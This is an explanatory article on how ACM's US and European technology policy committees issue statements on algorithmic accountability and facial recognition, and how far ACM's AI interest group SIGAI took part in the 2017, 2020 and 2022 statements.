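# ACM SIGAI and ACM's policy committees on algorithmic accountability

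## Who speaks for ACM on public policy, and where does SIGAI fit?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international membership society for computing. It publishes journals, runs conferences, gives awards and advises governments on technology through committees of volunteers. Much of its technical work happens in special interest groups, or SIGs, each devoted to one branch of the field; ACM lists bylaws for 36 of them. The group for artificial intelligence is SIGAI, formerly SIGART, which publishes the newsletter *AI Matters*. According to AIhub's *ACM SIGAI*, the group also sponsors conferences and awards, and its members are academic and industrial researchers, practitioners, software developers, end users and students.

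Since 2017, ACM's policy committees have issued a series of statements about algorithmic accountability, the idea that those who use an algorithm to make decisions must answer for those decisions and the harm they cause. Suppose a bank uses a program to screen loan applications, and the program turns down a woman who has never missed a payment. The bank must be able to investigate the refusal and correct it if it was a mistake, rather than just tell her that the computer decided. The bank remains responsible even if it bought the program from another company and nobody at the branch knows how it works.

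ACM's rules give little support for attributing such statements to ACM as a whole or for assuming that SIGAI wrote the ones about AI.

### The policy bodies and their names

In 2017 ACM's American policy body was the ACM US Public Policy Council, or USACM. It dealt with the US government on all computing policy except science and mathematics education, which a separate committee handled. ACM SIGAI's *USACM* (2017), a blog post of 19 May that introduced the council to SIGAI's members, lists its seven standing committees: accessibility, digital governance, intellectual property, law, security, privacy and voting. None was for AI, but algorithmic accountability had a working group, as did the Internet of Things and big data. By 2021 ACM listed an "AI & Algorithms" subcommittee, a level above a working group, with two co-chairs.

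USACM changed its name in 2018, apparently between April and July. An April press release (ACM, 2018) still used the old name, while a release of 2 July (ACM, 2018) used "US Technology Policy Committee (USACM)", keeping the old abbreviation. The abbreviation USTPC came into use later. SIGAI told its members about the change in *ACM Code of Ethics and USACM’s New Name* and congratulated the committee's new chair, James Hendler. The committee's place in the organisation also changed, but "USACM" in a 2017 document and "USTPC" in a 2022 one refer to the same committee.

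ACM's parallel body in Europe is the Europe Technology Policy Committee (Europe TPC), which in 2017 was called the ACM Europe Council Policy Committee (EUACM). According to ACM Europe Council's *ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee*, its statements reflect the expertise of the Europe Council's professional members, who come from the public and private sectors.

The Technology Policy Council (TPC), which ACM announced in September 2019, sits above these two committees. ACM had by then been active in policy for more than 25 years, and Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019) says the US and European committees would continue their work "under the auspices" of the new council. ACM's president said the council was created because issues such as online privacy and algorithmic bias cross national borders. Biometric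 Update's *ACM launches Technology Policy Council to guide advocacy efforts* reported that the council would coordinate ACM's policy agenda around the world and that one of its first projects was a series of short technical bulletins called TechBriefs. ACM's president appoints the council's chair.

The newest body, ACM's *Expanding Regions Technology Policy Committee*, describes its task as handling policy in regions that have no committee of their own and helping new regional committees get started. In October 2025, ACM used *Shape the Future of Tech Policy* (2025) to recruit for it among members worldwide.

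### How the US committee adopts a position

In 2017, USACM had authority to take official policy positions, and a majority of its Executive Committee decided them. SIGAI's blog post gives no other details of the procedure, so there may also have been drafting and review steps.

ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), dated 9 January, sets out the current, more detailed rules. A subcommittee for the policy area writes each document, which may be a statement, a set of principles, a letter or a reply to a government consultation. The wider USTPC then reviews the draft and comments on it. The Executive Committee and "ACM management", a term the procedures leave undefined, give final approval.

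The committee has more than 170 members, according to ACM, up from about 130 in 2021. Its Executive Committee, which approves positions, has five regular members: the chair, the vice chair, the immediate past chair and two members-at-large. ACM's president appoints the chair and vice chair in odd-numbered years, in consultation with the chair of the Technology Policy Council. The chair and vice chair then select the two members-at-large. An ACM roster from about 2023–24 still listed "Elected At-Large Members", so the committee seems to have stopped electing them since then. Every regular seat on the Executive Committee now depends, directly or indirectly, on an appointment by the president.

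Six more people belong to the Executive Committee because of other posts they hold. They are the chairs of the Technology Policy Council and of the European committee, ACM's president or a designee, and ACM's chief executive, chief operating officer and policy director. It is unclear whether they vote, because the procedures expressly deny a vote to Executive Committee members who sit on subcommittees ex officio but contain no such restriction for these six. The Technology Policy Council does not approve American statements as a body, but its chair sits on the committee, which fits the council's coordinating role.

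The main change since 2017 is therefore management's role. If SIGAI's description of the earlier rule was complete, about five volunteers could once commit USACM to a position by themselves. Today they also need the agreement of ACM's management.

### Whose view a statement represents

Under the 2017 rule, as SIGAI described it to its members, USACM's positions reflected the position of USACM "and not necessarily that of ACM". USACM put the same disclaimer at the foot of its press releases. Its April 2018 release on Facebook and privacy, for example, ends with a notice that USACM's statements represent its own views and not necessarily those of ACM.

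ACM has not always kept to the distinction itself. Earlier in the same release, one summary point begins "ACM strongly calls for Congress" to revisit the law on consent and privacy. A journalist or congressional aide who read only the summary would have taken this as the position of the whole society.

ACM Council is the society's highest governing authority. The *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* include ACM's "public position" among the "questions of importance" on which the society can seek its members' views or hold a vote. The procedure for a USTPC statement includes no such consultation or vote. The 2025 procedures do not repeat the old disclaimer, and one could argue that management's approval has brought the committee's statements closer to being ACM's own. But management agrees only that the committee may publish a statement, which is much weaker than adoption by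 the Council or a vote of the members. It is therefore safer to read a USTPC statement, like a USACM statement before it, as the view of the committee that issued it, and not necessarily that of ACM's members or SIGAI.

### The ways in for SIGAI's members

The 2025 procedures don't reserve a seat on USTPC for SIGAI or any other special interest group. Any ACM member in good standing can ask to join one or more subcommittees as a non-voting general member, and the USTPC chair decides after consulting the subcommittee's chair. General members must contribute to the work of at least one subcommittee. The Executive Committee must also seek out experts in its priority areas, and SIGAI would be an obvious place to look for experts on AI.

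The lack of a vote probably matters less than it sounds, because the Executive Committee casts the deciding votes and the subcommittee works out a statement's wording, which general members can help draft. However, ACM lets people pay dues to a SIG alone, as affiliates without voting rights in the wider society, and it is not obvious that SIGAI members who do this count as "members of ACM" for this purpose.

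Individuals from SIGAI have used this kind of opening. Larry Medsker joined USACM in May 2017 while he was SIGAI's public policy officer, an appointed volunteer who follows AI policy for the group. He later chaired USTPC from 2023 to 2025, according to ACM. But SIGAI had no authority to fill either committee position. Recruitment works similarly in Europe. ACM Europe Council's *ACM Europe TPC Policy News*, a collection of newsletters, includes a November 2023 invitation to join the European committee.

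The Technology Policy Council, however, has had seats for the SIGs. In August 2021 ACM listed Michel Beaudouin-Lafon and Jeanna Matthews as the council's two "SIG Representatives", and a roster published about two years later gives them the same title. Neither seems to have held an office in SIGAI. Matthews was newsletter editor, secretary/treasurer and then chair of SIGOPS, the group for operating systems, and afterwards chaired the SIG Governing Board, on which the heads of all the SIGs sit. The full list of Matthews's ACM posts includes no SIGAI office. Beaudouin-Lafon specializes in human-computer interaction. Beaudouin-Lafon's own biography, *Michel Beaudouin-Lafon*, mentions more than 25 years of activity in ACM and in SIGCHI, the group for that field, and a lifetime service award from SIGCHI, but nothing in SIGAI.

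So the two seats were for all the SIGs collectively, about three dozen of them, and SIGAI had at most a share in them. From 2020 to 2025 Matthews also co-chaired USTPC's subcommittee on AI and algorithms, the part of the committee closest to SIGAI's subject, but did not get that position through SIGAI.

It is less clear whether the seats still exist. Matthews appears as "Vice Chair / SIG Representative" for 2024–25, when ACM lists Virginia Dignum as the council's sole chair, but only as co-chair with Dignum for 2025–26. Beaudouin-Lafon became chair of the European committee in July 2024. The last clear record of a SIG representative is therefore from 2024–25. ACM's bylaws do not settle the question because they leave each council's composition to its charter.

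ACM has given particular SIGs seats on its Education Advisory Committee. In 2021 the committee had a representative from SIGCSE, the computer science education group, and by about 2023 it had added representatives from the SIGs for computers and society, human-computer interaction, graphics, high-performance computing and programming languages. SIGAI was not among them, and the policy committees had no seats for particular SIGs. USTPC's Executive Committee could create one on its own, because it can amend the operating procedures by majority vote.

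SIGAI also has an indirect channel through the SIG Governing Board. Its chair (Sanmay Das, in both rosters) sits on the board, where each regular SIG has one vote plus another for every thousand voting members or part of a thousand. The board elects four representatives to ACM Council. This gives SIGAI a voice in how ACM runs itself, but its connection to the text of a policy statement is remote.

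### Whether SIGAI could issue a position of its own

If SIGAI has no reserved place in the committees, it might publish a policy position under its own name. ACM's bylaws neither expressly permit nor forbid this. They define a SIG as a unit that members form to pursue long-term activity in a technical specialty, which describes technical work but does not obviously rule out comment on policy.

Several provisions limit what a SIG can do. It needs prior approval before it enters a relationship with an outside organisation that commits ACM's services, assets or name, which could plausibly include a joint declaration with a campaign group. ACM's rules override a SIG's own where they conflict, and ACM's Executive Committee can remove a SIG's officers for failing to comply with them. The bylaws of SIGCAS, the group for computers and society, list representing ACM to outsiders on technical questions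 among its purposes, but only "when authorized by the Council or the Executive Committee". SIGCHI's bylaws have the same clause. A SIG, then, may not speak for ACM on its own initiative, even on technical matters. The clause does not restrict a SIG from speaking for itself, and SIGCHI even counts "advocacy" for its field among its purposes.

There is also a precedent for a special interest group taking a position as a body before ACM's policy committee takes it up. SIGCHI set up a US public policy committee in late 2004, which wrote a policy statement on universal access to the internet, according to ACM SIGCHI's *SIGCHI’s Involvement in Public Policy*. SIGCHI's executive committee approved the statement on 20 February 2007, and the full USACM approved a revised version the following year.

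SIGAI could probably issue its own policy statement, provided it made clear that it was speaking only for SIGAI. ACM's *Structure and Functions of a Typical SIG* gives a group's executive committee the general power to make decisions on the group's behalf, and SIGCHI's executive committee used that power to issue a policy statement in 2007, with no recorded objection from ACM. That one case does not settle the question, because ACM may have changed its practice since, and SIGAI's own bylaws could contain a narrower or wider rule.

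## What did the 2017 statement ask for, and what did SIGAI do with it?

On 12 January 2017 USACM published its two-page *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, which covers programs that make decisions about people, or help people make them, in fields such as education, credit, healthcare and employment. It warns that some of these programs are so opaque that nobody can tell when their results are biased or wrong. It gives technical, economic and social reasons for this opacity: the method may be hard to explain, an explanation may cost too much or reveal trade secrets, and disclosing the input data may violate someone's privacy.

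The general rule is that policymakers should hold institutions that use algorithms to the same standards as institutions where people have traditionally made the decisions. If a bank may not reject applicants for being women, it may not use a program that does so either. Seven principles explain what this requires.

### The seven principles applied to one loan

Suppose a software company sold the bank the program that turned down the woman's loan application.

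*Awareness* means that everyone who builds, owns or uses such a system should know how it could be biased and what harm that could do. The software company and the bank's loan officers should know, for example, that a program can pick up prejudices from the past lending decisions it was trained on. A September 2017 letter in Communications of the ACM, on behalf of USACM and EUACM, describes the principle as a call to educate the public about how far decision making is automated. On that reading, the woman should also know that a program screened her application.

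Under *access and redress*, regulators should encourage procedures that let her question the refusal and get it corrected, but the bank has no direct duty to provide them. Under *accountability*, the bank is responsible for the refusal even if it cannot explain in detail how the program reached it. The *explanation* principle encourages the bank to explain both how the program works and why it refused her application. The statement calls explanations particularly important in public policy, so a public housing agency would be under more pressure to give one than a private bank.

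*Data provenance* concerns the records of past borrowers used to train the program. The software company should describe how it collected them and examine them for possible biases. For example, nearly all the borrowers might have been salaried employees, while the woman is self-employed. The statement favours public scrutiny of the data but allows restricted access where there are concerns about privacy, trade secrets or people gaming the system, so an auditor might see the data when the woman could not.

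*Auditability* requires a record of the model, the data and the decision, so that an investigator can reconstruct the refusal even if the bank has since updated the program. *Validation and testing* means the bank should routinely check for discriminatory harm, for example by comparing how often the program rejects men and women with similar finances.

The 2017 statement says institutions "should" bear responsibility, keep records and run tests, but it only encourages them to give explanations and publish their test results. The woman therefore has a stronger case for holding the bank responsible than for getting an explanation from it.

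None of the principles defines a fair lending decision. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, describes them as enabling human oversight, so that people can inspect a system and compare it with specific ethical standards. Matthews also gives cases in which companies resisted inspection. In Idaho, requests to explain drops in Medicaid benefits were first met with claims of trade secrecy. Forced disclosure later revealed incorrect input data and basic statistical flaws in the formula. In New York City, defence experts had no access for years to the source code of a program that matched DNA samples to suspects. The expert who finally reviewed it found poor software quality and undisclosed methods that discarded data that might have helped the defence.

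These cases expose a weakness in the trade-secret exception. The statement would give "qualified and authorized individuals" access to restricted data, but this only helps if someone other than the vendor can authorize them, and the statement doesn't specify who can.

### Who wrote it, and when SIGAI came in

The statement names no individual authors. ACM's press release of the same day, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), says that USACM's working group on algorithmic accountability, which the council had approved the previous June, began the work. By September 2017 the group's co-chairs were Jeanna Matthews and the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel. *USACM Panel on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, a post from the British research project UnBias, identifies Matthews as a coauthor of the statement. The press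 release also says that the full council approves such documents, whereas SIGAI's later account mentions only a vote of the Executive Committee.

On 19 May, four months after the statement came out, SIGAI's public policy officer, Larry Medsker, announced joining USACM. Medsker's goals, given in a post for ACM SIGAI, were to introduce AI matters into USACM's discussions and to relay ideas from USACM to SIGAI's members through the blog. On 25 May, EUACM approved the statement and the two committees reissued it jointly. Renee Dopplick, ACM's director of public policy, told USACM's members that the joint release would help expand the statement's impact on policy and in the media. The wording of the seven principles did not change, so Medsker cannot have shaped them as a member of USACM, and there is no evidence of informal influence before that.

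Garfinkel's case is less clear, because SIGAI's blog listed Garfinkel as a SIGAI member in October 2017. If Garfinkel had already joined by the second half of 2016, when the working group was presumably drafting, a SIGAI member may well have helped write the statement. But Garfinkel would have done so as a member of USACM's group, and nothing suggests that SIGAI asked for it.

SIGAI first became involved by publicizing the principles. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a blog post of 1 June, reprinted them in full, reported the joint release and invited comments. It did not endorse the principles on SIGAI's behalf or criticize them.

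### What counts as an explanation

Two weeks later, on 16 June, ACM SIGAI's blog post *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017) urged SIGAI to "provide input" on a question the statement had left open, namely what it means to explain how a decision-making AI system works. As a framework, the post recommended Ed Felten's article *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Felten argues that people who complain about an unexplained algorithm can mean four different things.

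They may be complaining about confidentiality, where somebody knows why the program refused the loan but will not tell, perhaps because the method is a trade secret. Felten regards this as a legal or institutional problem, since nothing in the algorithm prevents an explanation. Or they may be complaining about complexity, where the bank discloses everything but the program is too complicated to grasp as a whole. Even then, Felten argues, it is always possible to answer what-if questions, such as whether the woman would have got the loan if she had earned $1,000 more a year.

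People may also complain that a program seems unreasonable. In Felten's example, a credit program considers the colour of applicants' socks because sound studies have found that sock colour predicts default. The reason for a refusal is then clear, but nobody understands why sock colour should predict default. Finally, people may understand the program but think it unjust, and want a justification.

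The explanation principle deals best with complexity. It calls for an explanation of the specific decision as well as the general procedure, and answers to what-if questions can explain the decision. But those answers may not be much use, because a complex model can behave erratically. A commenter on Felten's article pointed out that an applicant who knows the results for an extra $500 or $1,000 of income can't infer the result for an extra $501.

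The principle does little about confidentiality, because it only encourages explanations, and the statement lists the loss of trade secrets among the drawbacks of transparency. It also does little about unreasonableness. If the bank tells the woman that her socks were the wrong colour, it has followed the principle, but she is no better off. Tom Dietterich, another commenter, suggested a partial remedy, which was for designers to base decisions on the causes of default where they can, rather than on things that merely correlate with it. A program could estimate an applicant's total debt from known loan payments, and the bank could then give that debt as its reason. But this goes beyond explaining the program to restricting how people build it. The principle cannot address injustice at all, since fully describing an unfair rule does not make it fair.

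Under the accountability principle, the bank is responsible for the refusal whether it keeps its reasons secret or has none it can put into words, so the woman at least knows whom to demand a justification from. But responsibility alone does not settle whether the refusal was a mistake. Somebody has to judge that from the records and test results that the other principles call for.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson makes a broader criticism along these lines in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022). She argues that the debate dwells too much on the opacity of algorithms and often equates accountability with transparency. Building on Mark Bovens, she treats accountability as a social practice in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public. The forum can question the actor, pass judgment and impose sanctions, and shared norms determine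 what the actor has to answer for. When a bridge collapses, investigators can work out who failed because there are standards for making beams, installing them and calculating their dimensions. Comparable norms for choosing training data, or for deciding when a model is accurate enough, are mostly informal or missing.

Johnson cites ACM's accountability and explanation principles as an example of the emphasis on explainability. This is a little unfair to the accountability principle, which expressly separates responsibility from the ability to explain. But the criticism identifies real gaps. The principles leave open who would hear the woman's complaint, how much testing would have been enough, and what would happen to the bank if it had done too little. The accountability principle also covers only the institutions that use an algorithm, while Johnson wants to hold designers accountable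 too, which here would include the software company.

The committees seem to have expected others to fill these gaps. In their letter in Communications of the ACM, the committees offered the principles as input to industry self-regulation, which they considered possible only where there is a consensus on standards. They suggested that if policymakers regulated instead, the principles could play the role that the Code of Fair Information Practices has played in privacy regulation.

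### SIGAI's part in the discussion

In the summer of 2017, USACM's working group was preparing a list of frequently asked questions about the statement for the media and policymakers. ACM SIGAI's *USACM ATA FAQ* (15 July 2017) printed the 25 draft questions, from "What is an algorithm?" to who is responsible for biased decisions, and asked members for suggestions. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithms and Algorithmic Transparency* (2 August 2017) reported that SIGAI had been asked to contribute expertise. So USACM's side sought technical help from SIGAI, but only after the principles were final.

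The August post also contains the most substantial comment on the subject from SIGAI's side. One draft answer compared an algorithm to a recipe that runs the same way each time. Medsker thought the word "algorithm" needed more care when applied to neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by repeatedly adjusting their internal parameters. The training procedure is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it works the same way in every application, so the refused applicant would learn almost nothing about her case from a description of it. Medsker argued that the choices people make when they build a particular system matter more for policy: which data they use, how they clean them, how they measure error and how they test the result. Among the seven principles, this moves the emphasis from explanation to data provenance and testing.

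The post drew six comments, while the May, June and July posts on USACM and its statement had drawn none. There is no record of whether USACM used any of this in its answers. Medsker was asking SIGAI's members questions, not announcing a view the group had adopted.

USACM held a panel on the statement at the National Press Club in Washington on 14 September. Garfinkel moderated and Matthews presented the principles. Medsker attended but was not on the panel, and reported the discussion to members in ACM SIGAI's *National Press Club USACM Panel* (2017). One idea discussed was an independent clearinghouse that might identify fair and problematic systems.

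Garfinkel reports in *A Peek at Proprietary Algorithms* that Dan Rubins, co-founder of the start-up Legal Robot, had already adopted the principles as the framework for the company's transparency report. Another panellist, Geoff Cohen, had investigated companies' algorithms and said that outsiders can inspect them, typically when a company is an acquisition target or faces a lawsuit. Trade secrecy therefore need not prevent an audit if someone has the power to demand one.

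### The joint group with IEEE

The panel also led to SIGAI's most concrete activity on the subject. One speaker, Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham, chaired a working group on a standard for algorithmic bias at IEEE, an engineering society that also develops technical standards. ACM SIGAI's *IEEE and ACM Collaborations on ATA* (1 October 2017) says that people at the event discussed ways for the two societies to speak jointly.

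By 15 October, when the blog published ACM SIGAI's *Joint Panel of ACM and IEEE*, a joint group had held conference calls. The post named four SIGAI members in the group: Garfinkel, Medsker, Sven Koenig (SIGAI's chair) and Nicholas Mattei (one of its ethics officers). But it describes only Stuart Shapiro, USACM's chair, as "representing ACM", and there is no sign that SIGAI's executive committee had given the four a mandate.

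The group's first plan was a session on bias and algorithmic accountability at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, in Toronto in May 2018. Proposals were due by 24 November 2017. SIGAI did not mention the plan again on its blog between then and the following spring, and it is unknown whether the group submitted a proposal.

The group did design a panel for the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which SIGAI had helped to found. AIES's *Panels* (2018) lists it for 2 February 2018 under the title "Prioritizing Ethical Considerations in Intelligent and Autonomous Systems – Who Sets the Standards?" The panel covered new technical standards that deal directly with ethics, including a British standard for robots and thirteen IEEE projects. John Havens of IEEE moderated, and the programme lists Garfinkel as a speaker for USACM but nobody for SIGAI.

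### Whether SIGAI endorsed the statement

In 2017, SIGAI's executive committee issued a "public policy statement" on developments in international travel policy. Koenig, Das and colleagues (2017) reproduce it in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*. Although the statement consists largely of ACM's existing position on scientists' freedom of movement, it removes much of the doubt about whether SIGAI could issue a policy statement under its own name. In 2016, SIGAI had also answered a White House request for information on the future of AI. The activity report mentions that SIGAI had started to participate in USACM, but it does not mention the statement on algorithms.

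An August 2017 blog post about predictive policing software also suggests that SIGAI had not settled on a view, at least on policing. In the post, ACM SIGAI called on the AI community to help investigate the software's accountability and transparency, and added, "We should then discuss our SIGAI position".

The next two annual reports contain no endorsement either. According to *ACM SIGAI Activity Report* (Koenig, Das and colleagues, 2018), Medsker worked with USACM's leadership and the Electronic Privacy Information Center to petition the White House science office for a formal process for public input into the work of a new government committee on AI. Medsker was also studying whether organisations' data practices were consistent with the recommendations of USACM's working groups on algorithms.

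That study continued in the year to June 2019. Koenig, Das and colleagues (2019), in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, add that Medsker joined USTPC's comments on a draft 20-year roadmap for AI research, represented SIGAI in two talks, one on transparency and ethics in AI, and moderated a panel for the Consumer Federation of America. They write that SIGAI participates in USTPC "via the ACM SIGAI public policy officer", and so count one officer's committee work as the group's participation. All three reports could have omitted an endorsement of the 2017 statement, but this seems unlikely, since they include details as small as $500 student prizes.

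USTPC kept using the statement. USTPC's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) recommended it to the US standards agency NIST in August 2021, and USTPC (2022) did the same in March 2022 in comments on the national plan for AI research. ACM's committees revised the principles later that year. In the comments to NIST, USTPC credits the endorsement to ACM's US and European policy committees and does not mention SIGAI.

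## What part did SIGAI play in the 2020 and 2022 statements?

In 2017 USACM asked institutions to take responsibility for their algorithms. On 30 June 2020 the same committee, by then called USTPC, went further and asked governments and companies to stop using facial recognition where it was likely to harm people's rights. Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces, either to check whether two pictures show the same person, as a phone does before it unlocks, or to search a database for people who resemble a suspect.

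### The call to suspend harmful uses

According to ACM (2020), the committee urged an immediate suspension of private and governmental uses "known or reasonably foreseeable to be prejudicial to established human and legal rights". This would include arresting people because a program picked them out, but would not normally include unlocking a phone. Because foreseeable harm is enough, the call applied to police forces even before they had made a wrongful arrest. James Hendler, then USTPC's chair, said that the technology had "many benign uses and a bright future" but was not yet reliably unbiased enough for decisions about people's lives, livelihoods or liberty.

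People soon described the call as broader than it was. VentureBeat's headline, *ACM calls for governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition*, dropped the condition about rights and named ACM instead of its US committee, though the article explained that the committee wanted a temporary moratorium. Even Hendler wrote of a halt to "virtually all government use" in The Next Web's *Federal agencies are rapidly increasing their use of facial recognition* (2021). That phrase overstates what the committee asked of governments and leaves out companies.

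The committee's main reason was its conclusion that the technology, when rigorously evaluated, too often gives results that are clearly biased by ethnicity, race, gender and other characteristics. Hendler cited an evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, in which most of the systems tested were clearly better at matching two images of the same person for some ethnic groups than for others. Hendler also mentioned a study, presumably Buolamwini and Gebru's, that found more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Matthews gives error rates of 34.7% and 0.8% for Buolamwini and Gebru's study. But their study tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, so NIST's evaluation is better evidence about a police search.

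The timing probably helped the statement get attention. VentureBeat reported that Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had halted or ended sales of facial recognition to police that month, and that Boston had banned the technology. The public had also just learned about Robert Williams of Detroit, apparently the first person police wrongly arrested because of a faulty match.

### What would end the suspension

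The statement also sets out principles in five areas. AIhub's *ACM statement on facial recognition technology* (2020) summarizes them.

On accuracy, the force would first have to understand how large the system's errors and biases are and how they could affect people. Anyone who reports error rates should break them down by sex, race and other relevant features. On transparency, the force should tell the public before and during the system's use, and describe the training data and the algorithm. On governance, it should have policies on the use of the system and its data before deployment. VentureBeat's summary also lists third-party audits and "robust government oversight".

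Under the principle on risk management, the strictest of them, nobody should deploy a system unless they can sufficiently eliminate or remedy its material risks to vulnerable groups and to society. None of the seven 2017 principles could rule out a system in this way. Finally, the organisation that deploys a system must be fully accountable under the law for the resulting harm, whereas in 2017 the committee wrote only that institutions should be "held responsible".

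Hendler's article explains what would have to happen before the committee withdrew its call. Hendler wanted experts to formally evaluate facial recognition systems and set standards for them, as they had done for fingerprint and DNA matching before police could rely on those methods. Researchers and regulators would also have to understand how the setting affects accuracy, because a program that works well on a family photo may fail on one taken from a moving police car on a misty night. Hendler wanted harmful uses to stop until governments could regulate them properly, but gave no error rate that would satisfy the committee.

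In August 2021, however, the Government Accountability Office reported that 18 of the 24 federal agencies it had surveyed used facial recognition and that 10 planned to expand their use. Some of those uses may have been harmless, so the figures do not show how many agencies were acting against the committee's advice.

### What SIGAI told its members

SIGAI's public policy officer, Larry Medsker, was writing about facial recognition before the statement. In *AI Policy Matters*, a column in SIGAI's newsletter, Medsker (2019) argued that the technology benefits society when well-meaning people use products designed for safety and trained on suitable data. One example was a Chinese system that tells individual pandas apart. Medsker called unethical uses a threat to society but also worried that "regulations could have negative consequences for AI researchers". He suggested that if respected groups,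 including professional societies, endorsed safe products, this might work better and faster than government rules. Nine months later, USTPC called for standards and regulation to be developed urgently.

ACM SIGAI's *AI and Facial Recognition*, a blog post of 10 June 2020, came closer to the committee's concerns. Medsker wrote it with a guest, the doctoral student Farhana Faruqe. They listed discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy among the dangers, and cited an error rate of up to 35% for non-white women. They also explained how a program can discriminate without using race, for example by relying on zip codes. But they saw valuable uses too, including finding missing people and "responsible policing", and complained that recent controversies ignored honest disagreement about ethics.

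The post raised the question of whether anyone should, or even could, ban such technologies instead of regulating them. USTPC answered it 20 days later, at least for harmful uses. Medsker, a committee member since 2017, may have known that a statement was coming, but the post does not mention one.

SIGAI publicized the statement on 11 July, in ACM SIGAI's *USTPC in the News* (2020). The post quotes the committee's findings on bias and the harm it does, but omits its call for a suspension by governments and companies. The post links to an NBC News story about the call, so SIGAI was not hiding it, but a member who read only the post would not have learned of it.

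The omission may just reflect the format, since the post was a short news round-up that also covered a Supreme Court brief and an award. The post recommended the linked items and thanked USTPC for its "representation of ACM to policymakers", but this praise does not commit SIGAI to supporting a suspension.

Medsker (2021) was sharper in tone but had a different target, "bad science" in facial recognition, especially research that tries to read human characteristics from faces. The column appeared in *AI Policy Matters*, and AIhub republished it on 4 June. Medsker, who in 2019 had worried that rules might hamper researchers, now wanted the profession to restrain some of them. Medsker noted that genetics, biomedicine and cybersecurity already limit what researchers may do, and that computing societies could likewise disapprove of harmful research.

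USTPC's call, by contrast, was about use. The column never mentions it. The column lists laws among the possible remedies but suggests that public and community pressure may be quicker and more acceptable than regulation. Medsker agreed with the committee that biased systems do harm, but over these two years mostly discussed options rather than recommending one, as the committee did. Medsker did not present the columns as SIGAI's position, and used them to invite readers' comments and gather ideas from SIGAI's members.

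### The industry's objection

ACM returned to facial recognition in a TechBrief, one of the Technology Policy Council's short bulletins. infoDOCKET's *A New ACM TechBrief Spotlights Privacy, Ethics Problems with Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported on it on 24 February. Hendler described the TechBrief as a complement to the 2020 statement. ACM says the series is meant mainly to inform, not to advocate particular policies, but this one has a clear point of view. It calls bias in facial recognition "pervasive and profound" and argues that responsible use needs careful, continuing governance. According to Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy*, it also holds that people should presume a system is biased "absent evidence to the contrary" and that high accuracy alone does not make a use responsible.

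Biometric Update reasonably found some of this contentious. The council wrote that companies and governments increasingly saw avoiding the technology as the only responsible choice, but it also noted that use was growing and did not reconcile the two claims.

The Security Industry Association (SIA), which represents over 1,200 companies, argued the opposite in a letter to the leaders of Congress. *SIA Letter Strengthening Public Trust for Facial Recognition* (2022) is dated eight days before the TechBrief and does not mention ACM. The association opposed blanket bans and moratoriums because they would also end beneficial uses, such as reuniting victims of human trafficking with their families. To address bias, it wanted buyers to choose from the best performers in NIST's tests. In 2019 NIST had found that the top algorithms had "undetectable" differences between demographic groups in false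 positives, where a program matches two different people. In January 2022 the 25 best algorithms had miss rates approaching 0.1% when searching more than 12 million mugshots.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all facial recognition is equally biased. It is also consistent with Hendler's evidence from NIST, because most systems can be biased even if the best are not. A strong NIST result is the kind of contrary evidence the TechBrief calls for.

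But the 0.1% figure is weak evidence about wrongful arrests, because it counts misses, in which the person is in the database and the program fails to find them. Robert Williams's case involved a false match. The 2019 finding concerns false matches, but it compares groups under test conditions, and a blurred picture from a street camera may give worse results. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that the best algorithms find the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million people, provided the face image is clear enough. This supports the association's confidence in the technology at airports, where travellers cooperate, more than in criminal investigations.

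Police can misuse the results of even a good algorithm. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes police who treated possible matches as probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate. The association partly anticipated this, because it also asked in its letter for training and for policies on how people use the software. Its argument is therefore strongest against a total ban, which USTPC had not proposed. It is weaker against a suspension of harmful uses, because NIST's results meet part of Hendler's first condition but do not show how well a system works in the field.

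As of 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* says that developers can reduce bias but not eliminate it in the near term. ACM still listed the TechBrief in September 2025, though it is unclear whether USTPC considers its conditions met.

### From seven principles to nine

In October 2022 ACM's committees replaced their focus on transparency with a wider set of requirements for algorithms in general. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) sets out nine principles, which ACM (2022) announced as the joint work of its US and European committees. The nine principles cover the subjects of the seven from 2017 and add four that had no principle of their own.

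| 2022 principle | Closest principle in 2017 | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and competency | None | Authority, expertise and a scientific basis |
| Minimizing harm | Awareness; validation and testing | Routine impact assessments |
| Security and privacy | None | Protection throughout a system's life |
| Transparency | Data provenance; validation and testing | Independent checks where life and well-being are at stake |
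| Interpretability and explainability | Explanation | A warning against after-the-fact rationalizations |
| Maintainability | None | Continuing records of tests, changes and errors |
| Contestability and auditability | Access and redress; auditability | Public auditing strategies |
| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability | Responsibility for the whole system in its setting |
| Limiting environmental impacts | None | Estimates of carbon emissions |

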